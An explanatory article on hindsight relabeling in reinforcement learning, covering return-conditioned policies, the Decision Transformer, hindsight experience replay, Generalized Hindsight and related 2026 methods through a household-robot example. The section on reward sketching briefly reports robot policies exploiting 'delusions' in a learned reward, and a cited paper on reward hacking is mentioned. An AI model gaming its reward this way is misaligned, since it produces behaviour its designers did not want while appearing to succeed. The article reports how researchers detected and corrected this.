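# Hindsight relabeling: attaching new rewards or outcome labels to behavior already recorded

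## Recorded behavior, outcome labels and policies that take a target as input

Hindsight relabeling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. A designer takes recordings of past behavior, computes a new description of what each one achieved, and trains a controller on the recordings with these descriptions as an extra input. After training, a user can enter the outcome they want as that input and, if training worked, get behavior that produces it.

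Hindsight relabeling goes back to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993, and roboticists still use it. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and a written instruction. When the robot fails at its task, the method relabels the attempt with a task the robot did accomplish.

### A robot and its log

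A household robot has to drive from the hall to its charging station. At each step it is in a state s (its position, battery level and other sensor readings) and takes an action a, which leads to the next state. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is called a trajectory, written τ. The designer scores each step with a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards, either over the whole episode or over the steps that remain. The sum over the remaining steps is also called the return-to-go.

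Suppose that each move costs 1 point and a collision costs another 5. On its first drive the robot clips a chair:

| Move | Reward | Return from here on | Return from here on, if a collision costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to corridor | −1 | −9 | −54 |
| Corridor to kitchen, left of the chair (collision) | −6 | −8 | −53 |
| Kitchen to living room | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Living room to charger | −1 | −1 | −1 |

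The last column is what the designer gets after deciding that collisions ought to cost 50. The drive is the same drive. Producing the new column took some addition and a record of where the collision happened. (Without a bump sensor, or a camera that caught the chair moving, no amount of addition would have produced it.)

A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, written π(a|s). The behavior policy, β(a|s), is the policy that controlled the robot while the data were recorded. It may be a person with a joystick, a script, an earlier version of the robot's software, or a mixture of these. A fixed collection of the resulting trajectories is a log. Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a log alone, without collecting new data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the usual reasons for doing this, which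 are that collecting new data is expensive in fields like robotics and healthcare and can be dangerous in healthcare and driving.

### An input with no meaning of its own

An ordinary policy acts to get whatever its training rewarded. The policies discussed here, written π(a|s,z), take a second input z, called the conditioning input. For the household robot, z could be a goal (such as the charger's coordinates), a description of a reward function (such as the penalty for a collision) or a target return (such as −9). *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) treats all of these as cases of one scheme in which z can be any function of the trajectory. The labeling function, z = I(τ), computes the label from a recorded trajectory τ.

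Two methods popularized the target return as an input. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed feeding rewards in as commands, in the form "get so much reward within so much time", instead of predicting them. For any two moments in a recording, the reward accumulated and the time elapsed between them form a training command that the recorded actions carried out. A run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples this way.

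In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built the first working versions of the method. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, then varied the return they requested. The requested and achieved returns had a correlation of about 0.98. Some agents did not produce very low returns when these were requested.

The second method, the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), uses the same type of network as language models. The network reads the last several steps, each consisting of a return-to-go, a state and an action, and learns to predict the next action. In training, the returns-to-go come from the log, as in the third column of the table. In use, a person sets the initial target, and the software subtracts the reward received after each step. For example, if a robot starts with a target of −9 and receives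 a reward of −1 for its first move, its new target is −8. Chen and colleagues found that the returns obtained closely followed those requested on most of their tasks. On one Atari game, they could request and obtain a higher return than that of the best episode in the log. The method is known to be weak on targets far from the training data, a problem that *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) tries to fix.

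Recent evidence weakens the case for using the Decision Transformer to get high scores. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) kept only the best trajectories in a log and trained a small network to copy them. The network beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine simulated locomotion datasets in which the whole reward arrives at the end. A policy with no conditioning input may do just as well if users only ever want the best outcome, but the input is useful when they want to choose among outcomes.

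The network learns what z means only from the training examples, where certain values of z often appear with certain actions. Before training, z is just a number that the network multiplies by random weights, so an input of −9 does not yet represent a return. If the designer had used energy use as z instead, the same network would have learned to respond to requests about energy.

Training can also leave the slot with hardly any meaning. Srivastava and colleagues found it extremely difficult to train plain networks reliably when they joined the command to the state. They got better results from designs in which the command changes how the network processes the rest of the input. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, report a similar problem in current robot models, where a label given as a phrase in the text instruction only weakly affects the part of the network that computes the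 movements.

To check whether a policy uses its input z, we can change z, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behavior changes. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a test on simulated vehicles in a maze, where the input is a direction of travel. The vehicles reached their goals 45.8% of the time with the learned direction and 0.2% of the time with the direction reversed, which shows that the policies were using their input.

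### Three moments at which to choose

Someone has to decide what z means, and they can do so as early as when the robot is collecting its data. For example, when an operator sends the robot to the charger, "charger" is recorded in the log as the label, and it means what the operator intended at the time.

The next chance to choose the labeling function comes after the drive, when a designer prepares the log for training. The designer can ignore the operator's instruction and label the same drive "reached the kitchen", or −9, or −54. Hindsight relabeling means making the choice at this point instead of the earlier one. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. A walk to the supermarket that goes past the dentist is also a successful walk to the dentist, a partly useful attempt at reaching the gym, and a failed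 attempt at reaching the office.

The last moment is when the trained policy is in use. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the choice made then as a separate conditioning function f(s), which supplies the value of z in each state, so that the robot acts on π(a|s,f(s)). The user chooses only this value, and its scale is already fixed. Someone who enters −54 into a policy trained with a 5-point collision penalty is requesting an episode far worse than the one in the table. Entering that value does not make the policy treat collisions as carrying a 50-point penalty.

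Changing the labels after training therefore normally means training again, because new labels change the data but not the trained network. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collect data from a simulated walking robot with no task reward, label that dataset with three different rewards (for standing, walking and running), and train a new policy for each. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026), by contrast, the policy was frozen. Changing the goal did not change its actions on any of the four benchmark datasets, because nothing in the policy depended on the goal. It responded only when an extra step adjusted its output.

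### Two ways of learning from labels

Relabeled data can train a policy by two routes, and nearly everything that goes wrong with relabeling goes wrong differently on each.

Outcome-conditioned imitation is ordinary supervised learning, the kind that trains a network to name the animal in a photograph. The photograph is now a state together with the outcome that followed, and the name is the action in the log. Emmons and colleagues write the objective as

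maximize Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ), summed over all trajectories and all steps t,

where zₜ is a label computed from the rest of the trajectory after step t. Each training step nudges the network toward giving the logged action a higher probability. Nobody asks whether the action was a good one. It was a good way of getting the outcome that it got, or at any rate it came before that outcome.

With few states and actions one can do the same thing by counting, as Srivastava and colleagues point out:

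π(a|s,z) = (times that action a followed state s and outcome z came of it) / (times that outcome z came of state s).

If the log contains 10 visits to the corridor that ended in a return of −8, and the robot went left in 7 of them, the policy goes left with probability 0.7 when the requested return is −8. A neural network approximates these fractions and interpolates between them.

Value-based learning estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its central object is the action-value function Q(s,a), the expected sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and acting by a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy these values satisfy the Bellman equation. Adding the conditioning input z, and writing r_z for the reward function that z stands for, it reads

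Q(s,a,z) = r_z(s,a) + the expected value of max over a′ of Q(s′,a′,z),

where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the worth of the best action that can follow it. Many algorithms multiply the second term by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Training takes single steps from the log and shrinks the squared difference between the two sides. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q.

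The two routes can lead to very different results. In a second drive from the log, for example, the robot passes the chair on the right without touching it and reaches the kitchen, losing 1 point for each of its two moves. It then turns into the bedroom, where its battery dies, and loses 21 points for that last move. The return is −23.

An imitation policy given the best return in the log, −9, as its target reproduces the first drive. In the corridor the target is −8, and only going left ever led to −8, so the robot goes left and hits the chair. If the designer relabels the log with a collision penalty of 50, the best return becomes −23, and the policy given that target reproduces the other recorded drive. The robot then passes the chair on the right, as desired, but runs out of battery in the bedroom.

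Value-based learning gets the robot to the charger cleanly under either penalty. Moving on from the living room is worth −1, so going there from the kitchen is worth −2. In the corridor, passing on the right is worth −3, which is −1 for the move plus −2 for the better of the two ways onward from the kitchen. Passing on the left is worth −8, or −53 under the new penalty. The total from the hall is −4, a return that neither drive achieved. It comes from combining the first half of one trajectory with the second half of the other, which is usually called stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that return-conditioned imitation cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data.

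Value-based learning does not always perform best. It trains its estimates on its other estimates, which can make training unstable, and it may greatly overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the log. Emmons and colleagues found that, on maze tasks designed to require stitching, imitation with a goal as the label beat every value-based method they compared, so the choice of label matters as well as the method.

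The routes also differ in which labels they can use. Value-based learning needs a label that yields a reward for every step. It can then reuse the old steps because the goal influences the robot's actions but not how the world responds to them, as Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) observe in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Imitation can use any label computable from a trajectory, a point that Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021) build on in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*. But it needs a log in which the requested outcome occurs often enough.

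### Discovering the mistake late

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, note that in practice people arrive at a reward function by trial and error, and that repeating the whole learning process for each attempt wastes a lot of data. Sending a machine out to gather new experience for every correction is also slow, and it is a safety risk because it exposes people to whatever the half-trained machine does in the meantime. A designer who can relabel the existing log and retrain avoids much of this.

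*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes using a learned reward to relabel more than 400 hours of recordings from robot arms. For each new task, people drew curves over some of the videos to show how well things were going. A network learned to predict the curves and then scored every recording, including those made for other tasks. A policy learned from the scored recordings without interacting with a robot during training. Early policies often exploited what the team called delusions, undesired behavior that the learned reward scored highly. To correct this, a person annotated episodes showing the delusion, and the team retrained the reward network on them and trained a new policy. Two or three rounds were typically enough.

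It is encouraging that each repair relied mostly on old recordings. But the people marking up the videos could correct a delusion only after they had seen it, and they generally saw it in new recordings of a faulty policy running on a real robot.

Retraining on a corrected reward can also go wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that its repaired rewards mostly worked when used to train new policies. But in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, the policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

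How much a designer can leave undecided until after recording depends on what the log recorded, how often the outcome now wanted occurred in it, and how much of that outcome was luck. At one extreme, the log would serve any purpose, and a team could record first and work out what it wanted afterwards. At the other, the log would be so shaped by its collectors' purposes that new labels could do little more than rename the old behavior.

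## Relabeling an episode with another goal or another reward function

A robot that gets a reward only when it succeeds learns very little from its failures, and early in training it almost always fails. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. A standard learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed. A person would also notice that the shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight experience replay (HER) lets a learning algorithm use that information.

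### Storing the same episode twice

HER uses value-based learning, with a goal g as the conditioning input. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no test that software can run on any state, such as "is the robot in the bedroom?" A step earns 0 if it ends in a state that passes the test and −1 otherwise. Training repeats the following loop:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state, and run the current policy with some random noise in its actions.
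2. Store each step (state, action, reward, next state) together with g in a memory called the replay buffer.
3. Pick one or more replacement goals g′. In the simplest version, g′ is whatever the last state of the episode achieved.
4. Recompute the reward of each step for g′, and store the steps again with g′ and the new rewards.
5. Draw random steps from the buffer, with original and replacement goals mixed together, and adjust the network so that its estimates come closer to satisfying the Bellman equation.

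The household robot's second drive is a good candidate for this treatment. It set out for the charger and ended in the bedroom with a flat battery. With HER's rewards in place of the points used earlier, the drive looks like this:

| Move | Goal: charger (original) | Goal: bedroom | Goal: kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to corridor | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Corridor to kitchen | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Kitchen to bedroom | −1 | 0 | −1 |

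Every entry in the charger column is −1, so the network can't learn from it where the charger is. The bedroom column contains a 0. If the episode counts as over once the robot reaches its goal, turning into the bedroom from the kitchen is worth 0, the move before it is worth −1, and the first move is worth −2. The network can start to learn a route to the bedroom from these values, even though the robot was never assigned the bedroom as a goal.

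### Why the goal can be swapped

We can relabel the robot's steps as if it had been heading for the bedroom because the next state s′ does not depend on the goal. Turning into the bedroom from the kitchen puts the robot in the bedroom wherever it was trying to go. In the Bellman equation, the goal appears only in the reward, which software can recompute, and in Q, which the network evaluates again anyway.

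The original goal did affect which action the robot chose. But the update only needs to know what happened after the action, and it would be the same if the robot had picked the action by rolling dice. Algorithms with this property are called off-policy, and HER works with any of them. (If chance affected the outcome, choosing the goal afterwards can still introduce a bias.)

Other algorithms depend on how likely the action was. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* uses one that raises the probability of actions from successful attempts, assuming that the robot chose them while following the instruction in the label. Relabeling makes that assumption false. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all steps up to the current one. The median product in the paper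 was about 2 in a trillion, so most of the data would have had almost no effect on training. Training with the exact correction did worse than training without relabeling. The team instead used only the ratio at the current step, which had a median of 0.94, and accepted a small bias.

### Flipping bits and pushing boxes

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried HER on a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one of them. The program has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row, and it gets a reward of −1 for each step until the rows match. The solution is to flip the bits that differ, but the program has to learn this from rewards. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a program that flips bits at random will almost never get a reward other than −1. Bonuses for visiting new states do not help, because the program already visits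 plenty of new states and there are too many to explore.

A standard value-based learner solved the problem for up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows. With HER, Andrychowicz and colleagues got the same learner to solve it for up to 50 bits, or about a quadrillion rows. The problem suits the method unusually well because flipping a bit has the same effect in every row, so what the network learns about reaching one row carries over to the others.

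The robot-arm tests are more convincing. In separate tasks, a simulated arm had to push a box to a spot on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of the arm's reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The goal was the object's target position, and an attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of it, or 20 cm for the puck. Without HER, the learner solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting new states led to some progress on sliding the puck but none on the other two. With HER, the learner solved all three almost perfectly.

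The team made the lifting task easier to learn by starting half of its training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some targets lay on the table. They also moved the lifting policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it with 1 cm of random error in the positions it received, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

HER also helped when only one goal mattered, and learning was faster still when the training episodes had many different goals. Surprisingly, the learner failed on all three tasks, with or without HER, when the reward depended on the box's distance from the target, although distance gives more information than a bare yes or no. The team tried several such rewards, and none worked. They suggest that these rewards punish the robot for moving the box the wrong way, and some of their policies learned not to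 touch the box at all.

### Which goals to use as replacements

An episode usually passes through many states, and each could serve as a replacement goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among them. The last column shows how each way works for the household robot's move from the corridor to the kitchen.

| Strategy | Replacement goals for a step | Example |
|---|---|---|
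| Final | The last state of the episode | Bedroom |
| Future | k random states from later in the episode | Kitchen or bedroom |
| Episode | k random states from anywhere in the episode | Any room on this drive |
| Random | k random states from all of training so far | Any room on any drive |

Every strategy except "random" solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. "Future" with k set to 4 or 8 did best overall, and only "future" came close to perfect on sliding, so the most useful goals to practice seem to be those the robot is about to reach. With k above 8, performance fell because too little of the buffer still carried the original goals.

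That advice has a drawback. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) points out that HER can learn only about goals on paths the agent has taken, and in a large environment those paths cover a small part of what someone might ask for. If the robot has never been in the attic, relabeling its drives can't produce a successful trip there. The network may still generalize from nearby goals, as it did with the bits, but relabeling doesn't guarantee that it will.

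### Replacing the whole reward function

Goals cannot express everything people want. For example, someone may want the robot to be quick in the morning and quiet at night, neither of which is a place it can reach. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) extends relabeling to such cases by letting z stand for a whole reward function r(s,a|z). z can be, for instance, a list of weights on speed, energy use and distance from obstacles.

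Computing the rewards is no harder than before, but choosing the label z is difficult. If z is a goal, it can be a state the episode reached. But if z is a set of weights, every trajectory gets a score under every set, so it isn't obvious which sets the trajectory is a good example of.

Inferring a reward function from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. It normally starts with an expert's behavior and looks for the reward function that the expert was maximizing. Li and colleagues use a rough version of it on the robot's own attempts. They draw K candidate reward functions v₁, …, v_K at random and compare the new trajectory τ with N recent ones, τ₁ to τ_N. The new label is

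z′ = the candidate v_k with the largest value of (1/N) · Σⱼ 1[R(τ|v_k) ≥ R(τⱼ|v_k)],

where R(τ|v) is the return of τ under reward function v, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum counts how many recent trajectories τ equals or beats, so the rule picks the reward function that puts τ in the highest percentile.

Scoring N old trajectories under K reward functions takes time. Li and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper rule, which they also use to break ties:

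z′ = the candidate v_k with the largest value of R(τ|v_k) − V(s₀,v_k).

Here V(s₀,v_k) is the learner's estimate of the return that its current policy would get from the same starting state. The trajectory's return minus this estimate is called the advantage. This rule needs no old trajectories, but it needs a fairly accurate V.

Li and colleagues explain why it fails to pick the candidate with the highest return, which would be simpler than either rule. If one reward function in the family always gives a point more per step than the best of the others, every trajectory scores highest on that function, whatever the robot did, and they all get the same label.

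### Three drives and two rewards

Suppose the household robot has driven to the charger three times, and there are two candidate rewards. "Fast" subtracts 1 point per second, and "gentle" subtracts 1 point per bump. The current policy's expected total is −45 on "fast" and −4 on "gentle". Each cell gives the figure for "fast" first and "gentle" second.

| Drive | Return | Percentile | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
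| A: 30 seconds, 6 bumps | −30 / −6 | 3/3 / 1/3 | +15 / −2 |
| B: 40 seconds, 3 bumps | −40 / −3 | 2/3 / 2/3 | +5 / +1 |
| C: 60 seconds, no bumps | −60 / 0 | 1/3 / 3/3 | −15 / +4 |

If we label each drive with the reward that gives it the highest return, all three become examples of gentle driving, even drive A, which hit six things. This happens only because each drive lasts more seconds than it has bumps.

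The percentile rule, comparing each drive with all three, labels A "fast" and C "gentle", as a person would. Drive B ranks second on both rewards, so the advantage breaks the tie in favor of "fast". But this tie-break depends on the units. If "fast" subtracted 1 point per minute, drive B's advantage on it would shrink from 5 to less than 0.1, and B would become "gentle". Subtracting V removes a constant bonus but doesn't correct for a difference in units, while percentiles are unaffected by either.

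Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, reached a similar idea at about the same time and gave it a more general form. They choose labels at random with probabilities

q(z|τ) ∝ p(z) · exp(R(τ|z) − log Z(z)),

where p(z) is how common the task is and Z(z) is a normalizing term that is larger for tasks on which high returns are easy to get. Relabeling with the final state, as in HER, is a special case. It follows from a reward of minus infinity for ending anywhere but at the goal, since the only label with a nonzero probability is then the place where the episode did end.

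We can apply this formula to the three drives, treating both tasks as equally common and estimating Z as the average of exp(R) over the drives. It still labels drive A "fast" and drive C "gentle". It now labels drive B "gentle", with odds of about a thousand to one, because drive B scored 10 points below the best drive on "fast" but only 3 below on "gentle".

So the rules give the same label to each drive that was good at something, but different labels to the mediocre one. A poorly chosen label does little harm in value-based learning. It is less instructive, but the recomputed rewards are still correct. It does more harm in imitation learning, which treats the logged actions as the right way to do whatever the label specifies. Eysenbach and colleagues use their labels for both kinds of training.

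### Testing Generalized Hindsight

Li and colleagues tested their two rules in five simulated environments:

| Environment | What the label sets |
|---|---|
| PointTrajectory (a point on a plane) | The shape and direction of a wavy path to follow |
| PointReacher (a point on a plane) | A goal, an obstacle, and the weights on reaching one, avoiding the other and saving energy |
| Fetch (a robot arm) | The same, in three dimensions |
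| HalfCheetahMultiObjective (a two-legged runner) | The weights on speed, rotation, height and energy use |
| AntDirection (a four-legged walker) | The direction in which to run |

They compared the rules with three baselines: no relabeling, relabeling each trajectory with randomly drawn tasks, and HER. They could use HER only in PointReacher and Fetch, where part of the label is a goal.

Both rules learned faster than every baseline and ended with better performance in all five environments. Li and colleagues report that, in the best case, the percentile rule needed only 20% as many interactions with the environment as the baselines. The comparison with random tasks is the most informative because random relabeling also reuses old data, so the advantage over it must come from choosing the labels well.

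To check the labels directly, the team also trained a policy for PointReacher and ran it on 1,000 random tasks, so they knew which task each trajectory was meant for. Each rule then picked a label from 100 random candidates. The percentile rule's labels were fairly close to the true energy weights, with some noise. The advantage rule was slightly more precise, except when the weight on energy was large. Picking the label with the highest return did poorly.

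### What both methods need from the data

HER and Generalized Hindsight both require that software can compute the new reward from the stored data. For HER, the software must be able to determine which goals a stored state satisfies. The rewards in Generalized Hindsight use positions, speeds and the size of each action (as a measure of energy), all of which are in the buffer. Being able to compute a new reward does not mean that the stored behavior is useful for it.

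Relabeling also requires the new task to have the same dynamics as the old one. In PointReacher, the obstacle exists only in the reward function, so the point can move straight through it and lose some reward. Li and colleagues can therefore put the obstacle somewhere else and rescore an old path correctly. They present this as a way to practice for safety-critical tasks without going near anything dangerous. It would not work with a real chair, because if someone moved the chair onto the path of a recorded drive, a robot repeating that drive would hit it. The stored next state would then be wrong, and recomputing the reward would not correct it.

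Neither method was designed for a fixed log. In the robot-arm experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues alternated between running 16 new episodes and making 40 training updates, repeating this cycle 10,000 times. The new episodes correct the network's mistakes. If the network greatly overestimates an action's value, the policy tries the action, and the poor result goes into the buffer. With a fixed log, the policy can't try the action, so the mistake can remain.

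New episodes also make the labels more demanding. Early episodes end in places that are easy to reach, so the replacement goals start easy and get harder as the policy improves. The percentile rule also gets stricter, because it compares each trajectory with recent ones. A designer can apply the same relabeling step to a fixed log, but without these two benefits.

### Learning about every goal at once

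Kaelbling's original method relabeled each step with every possible goal, rather than choosing a few, in problems small enough to fit in a table. With neural networks, using every goal soon requires too much computation, since relabeling every step with 512 goals means processing 512 times as much data.

Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), a method from Matthews and colleagues, avoids running the network separately for each goal. An ordinary goal-conditioned network takes a state and a goal and estimates the value of each action. LEO's network takes only the state and estimates the value of each action for every goal in one pass. To pursue a particular goal, the software uses only the values for that goal.

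LEO was tested on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, with 512 goals such as standing next to a furnace or owning a stone pickaxe. The usual form of HER assumes that each state achieves one goal, but a Craftax player can own a pickaxe and stand next to a furnace at the same time, so the HER baseline used a variant that picks among the goals achieved. LEO ran only 34% slower than training on a single goal per step, and 264 times faster than relabeling every step with every goal.

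LEO beat the same learner with HER on the full game, but lost to it on a simpler version with 136 goals and was often worse on easy goals. Matthews and colleagues think LEO's weaker results arise because its network has to divide its capacity among all the goals, even though only one matters at any moment. To address this, they train an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside LEO. In one version, the agent chooses actions using a weighted average of the two networks' estimates.

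For example, the ordinary network never learned to collect coal when trained alone. LEO learned to do it early on, though not well, and produced some successful episodes from which the ordinary network learned to do it reliably. The combined method gave the best results on both versions of the game.

Relabeling can make training unstable even when swapping goals is legitimate in theory. LEO's value estimates often diverged until the team forced them to stay between 0 and 1. Learning about every goal from every step also helps little with goals that hardly any step achieves. After a billion steps of training, the success rate was zero on many of the 512 goals, including making iron tools and reaching the deeper dungeon levels.

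LEO also needs a finite list of goals and a way to compute the reward for each. For positions in a maze, Matthews and colleagues laid a grid over the floor and treated each grid point as a goal. A grid would be impractical for goals with many dimensions.

### Other uses in 2026

Many researchers still use HER for its original purpose. *SUN* (2026), a method for seeking out novel states, trains a value function to estimate how well the agent can reach any given state. Early in training, the agent rarely reaches its target state, so nearly all the examples are failures, and HER adds successful ones.

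*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) does the same for language models. The prompt gives a target number, which the model has to reach in several steps of arithmetic. When the model reaches a different number, the method replaces the target in the prompt with the number the derivation actually produces, so the failed attempt becomes a correct solution to another problem. The new target has to be that number because relabeling a miscalculation as a success would teach the model to miscalculate.

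*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies goal relabeling to a fixed collection of failed runs by language-model agents. Suppose an agent has to find a supplier below a certain price, compares seven, and picks one that is slightly too expensive. The run failed, but it is a good answer to a request to compare suppliers. AgentHER has one language model write such a request and another check it, and leaves the run unchanged.

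Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, and fine-tuned several older models on them, including GPT-4o, after AgentHER had given the failed runs new requests. On held-out tasks, the models' success rates were 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning on the successful runs alone. They were also 12 to 13 points higher than in a control condition that used the same 3,000 failures with their original requests, so the gain came from the new labels and not just from more data. Because the models learn by imitation, wrong labels would do real damage, but human raters judged 97.1% of the new requests on WebArena to be correct.

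In all of these methods, someone decides before training what kind of thing a goal is. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, leave part of that decision until the policy is in use. They start from a common practice with fixed logs of robot behavior, which is to use an entire recorded state as the goal. For the household robot, this would mean reaching the charger with exactly 43% battery and facing the same way as in the recording. Most of the recorded state is irrelevant, and having to match all of it makes the goal much harder to reach.

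Their solution adds a query to the goal, which is a list of zeros and ones marking the variables that count. With D variables, a goal state g and a query q, a state s′ is a success if

(1/number of ones in q) · Σᵢ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the D variables and ε is a tolerance. A recorded state that matches g in every respect also matches it in any selection of respects, so each relabeled step can serve as an example for many queries. Training pairs each step with a randomly drawn query, and the policy receives the query as part of its input. Afterwards, a user can ask for the charger at any battery level, or for a particular battery level anywhere in the house, without retraining.

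On simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, the average success rate rose from 24.5% with whole states as goals to 55.0% with queries. Policies trained only on the variables used for scoring in the benchmark reached 60.6%, but they cannot handle any other query. Queries made no difference in mazes where the only variable is the position of a point, as one would expect. For a four-legged robot in a maze, queries lowered the success rates of two of the value-based learners, from 82% to 54% and from 61% to 30%.

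Vélez García and colleagues also gave a single trained policy different queries on a one-cube task. Depending on the query, the policy could place the cube, turn it, or move its own gripper to a given position. It still had difficulty getting the cube's position and orientation right together, even though the log recorded both.

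## Relabeling with any statistic of the trajectory

Someone might want the household robot to spend half of a drive at full speed and half standing still, or to drive the way it did in a particular recording. These requests are neither goals nor reward functions. In 2021, Furuta and colleagues noticed that the methods for relabeling with goals, reward functions and returns all follow one recipe, which also covers requests like these. They call it hindsight information matching.

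### The matching objective

A feature function Φ(s,a) extracts relevant information from each step, such as the robot's speed, reward or position. It can also return the entire state. Applying Φ to every step turns a trajectory into a list of features φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_T. A statistic, such as the last entry or the sum, then summarizes the list. The labeling function I(τ) combines the feature function and the statistic.

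The aim is a policy whose behavior has the statistic that the user requested:

minimize over π the expected value of D(I(τ), z),

where z is a request drawn from a distribution p(z), τ is a trajectory that the policy π(a|s,z) produces for that request, and D is a distance that equals 0 when its two arguments match and is positive otherwise.

Minimizing this directly would mean running the policy on many requests and measuring how far off it was each time. Relabeling instead takes any recorded trajectory τ and sets the request z to I(τ). Then D(I(τ), z) = D(I(τ), I(τ)) = 0, and since a distance can't be negative, no trajectory could satisfy that request better. For example, even a terrible drive with four bumps perfectly satisfies a request for four bumps.

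This argument applies only to the recorded trajectory, but the objective averages over everything the policy does when given the request. If the recorded outcome depended partly on chance, the same actions may lead to a different outcome next time.

The objective has since spread beyond simulated robots. *Hindsight Planner* (2024), for example, adopts it for a planner that carries out written instructions.

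### Five kinds of label

Furuta and colleagues sorted earlier methods into four kinds by their choice of I(τ) and added a fifth. The last column shows each kind applied to the household robot's first drive, in which the robot reached the charger after one collision.

| Kind of label | I(τ) | Example of a method | Label for the first drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | φ_T | Hindsight experience replay | At the charger |
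| Best-fitting task | The task z with the largest Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ,z) | Generalized Hindsight | "Fast", say, and not "gentle" |
| Return | Σ γᵗ rₜ | Decision Transformer | −9 |
| Whole trajectory | τ | One-shot imitation | The full sequence of states |
| Distribution of a feature | Histogram of φ₁, …, φ_T | Categorical Decision Transformer | Reward of −1 on 75% of moves and −6 on 25% |

The second row is a simplification, because Generalized Hindsight doesn't use the plain maximum.

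The kinds differ in how much of the trajectory they keep. Consider three drives of four steps each, with speed as the feature:

| Drive | Speeds | Sum | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | All steps at 1 |
| Stop-and-go | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 4 | Half at 2, half at 0 |
| Sprint, then rest | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | Half at 2, half at 0 |

If the label is the sum, all three drives have the same label, so a policy trained on them may produce any of them when given a target sum of 4. A histogram distinguishes the steady drive from the other two, but only the full sequence distinguishes all three.

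### Summing, binning and reading backwards

The Generalized Decision Transformer replaces the Decision Transformer's return-to-go with a statistic of the remaining steps. The designer chooses a feature function and an aggregator that combines the features of those steps into one label. If the feature is the reward and the aggregator is a sum, the result is the original Decision Transformer.

The Categorical Decision Transformer (CDT) replaces the sum with a histogram. The software divides the feature's range into bins (31 in the experiments) and writes each step as a list bₜ with a 1 for the bin it falls into and 0 for the rest. It then works backwards from the end of the trajectory:

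hₜ ∝ bₜ + γ hₜ₊₁,

with the second term left out at the last step. The histogram hₜ is the label for step t. With γ = 1, the stop-and-go drive and the sprint both start with a histogram of half 2 and half 0. By the third step the sprint's histogram is all 0, while the other is still half and half. So the series of histograms over a drive contains some information about order, although the first one alone does not.

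When there are several features, CDT makes a separate histogram for each. This keeps the input small but loses information about how the features vary together. For example, separate histograms of eastward and northward speed don't show whether the robot was fast in both directions at once.

The Bi-directional Decision Transformer (BDT) uses a second transformer to summarize the trajectory. This transformer reads the states in reverse order and learns what to extract from them, so the user can supply an example trajectory instead of naming a feature.

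CDT and DT also differ in how their inputs change during use. DT's target changes with the rewards the robot receives. In CDT's evaluation, the input at each step is a histogram of the rest of the target trajectory from that step on. These histograms are fixed in advance, so they don't change if the robot falls behind.

### Why imitation accepts any statistic

Outcome-conditioned imitation needs only a label and the logged action. Training never computes D, and the label can equally be a number, a histogram or the output of another network.

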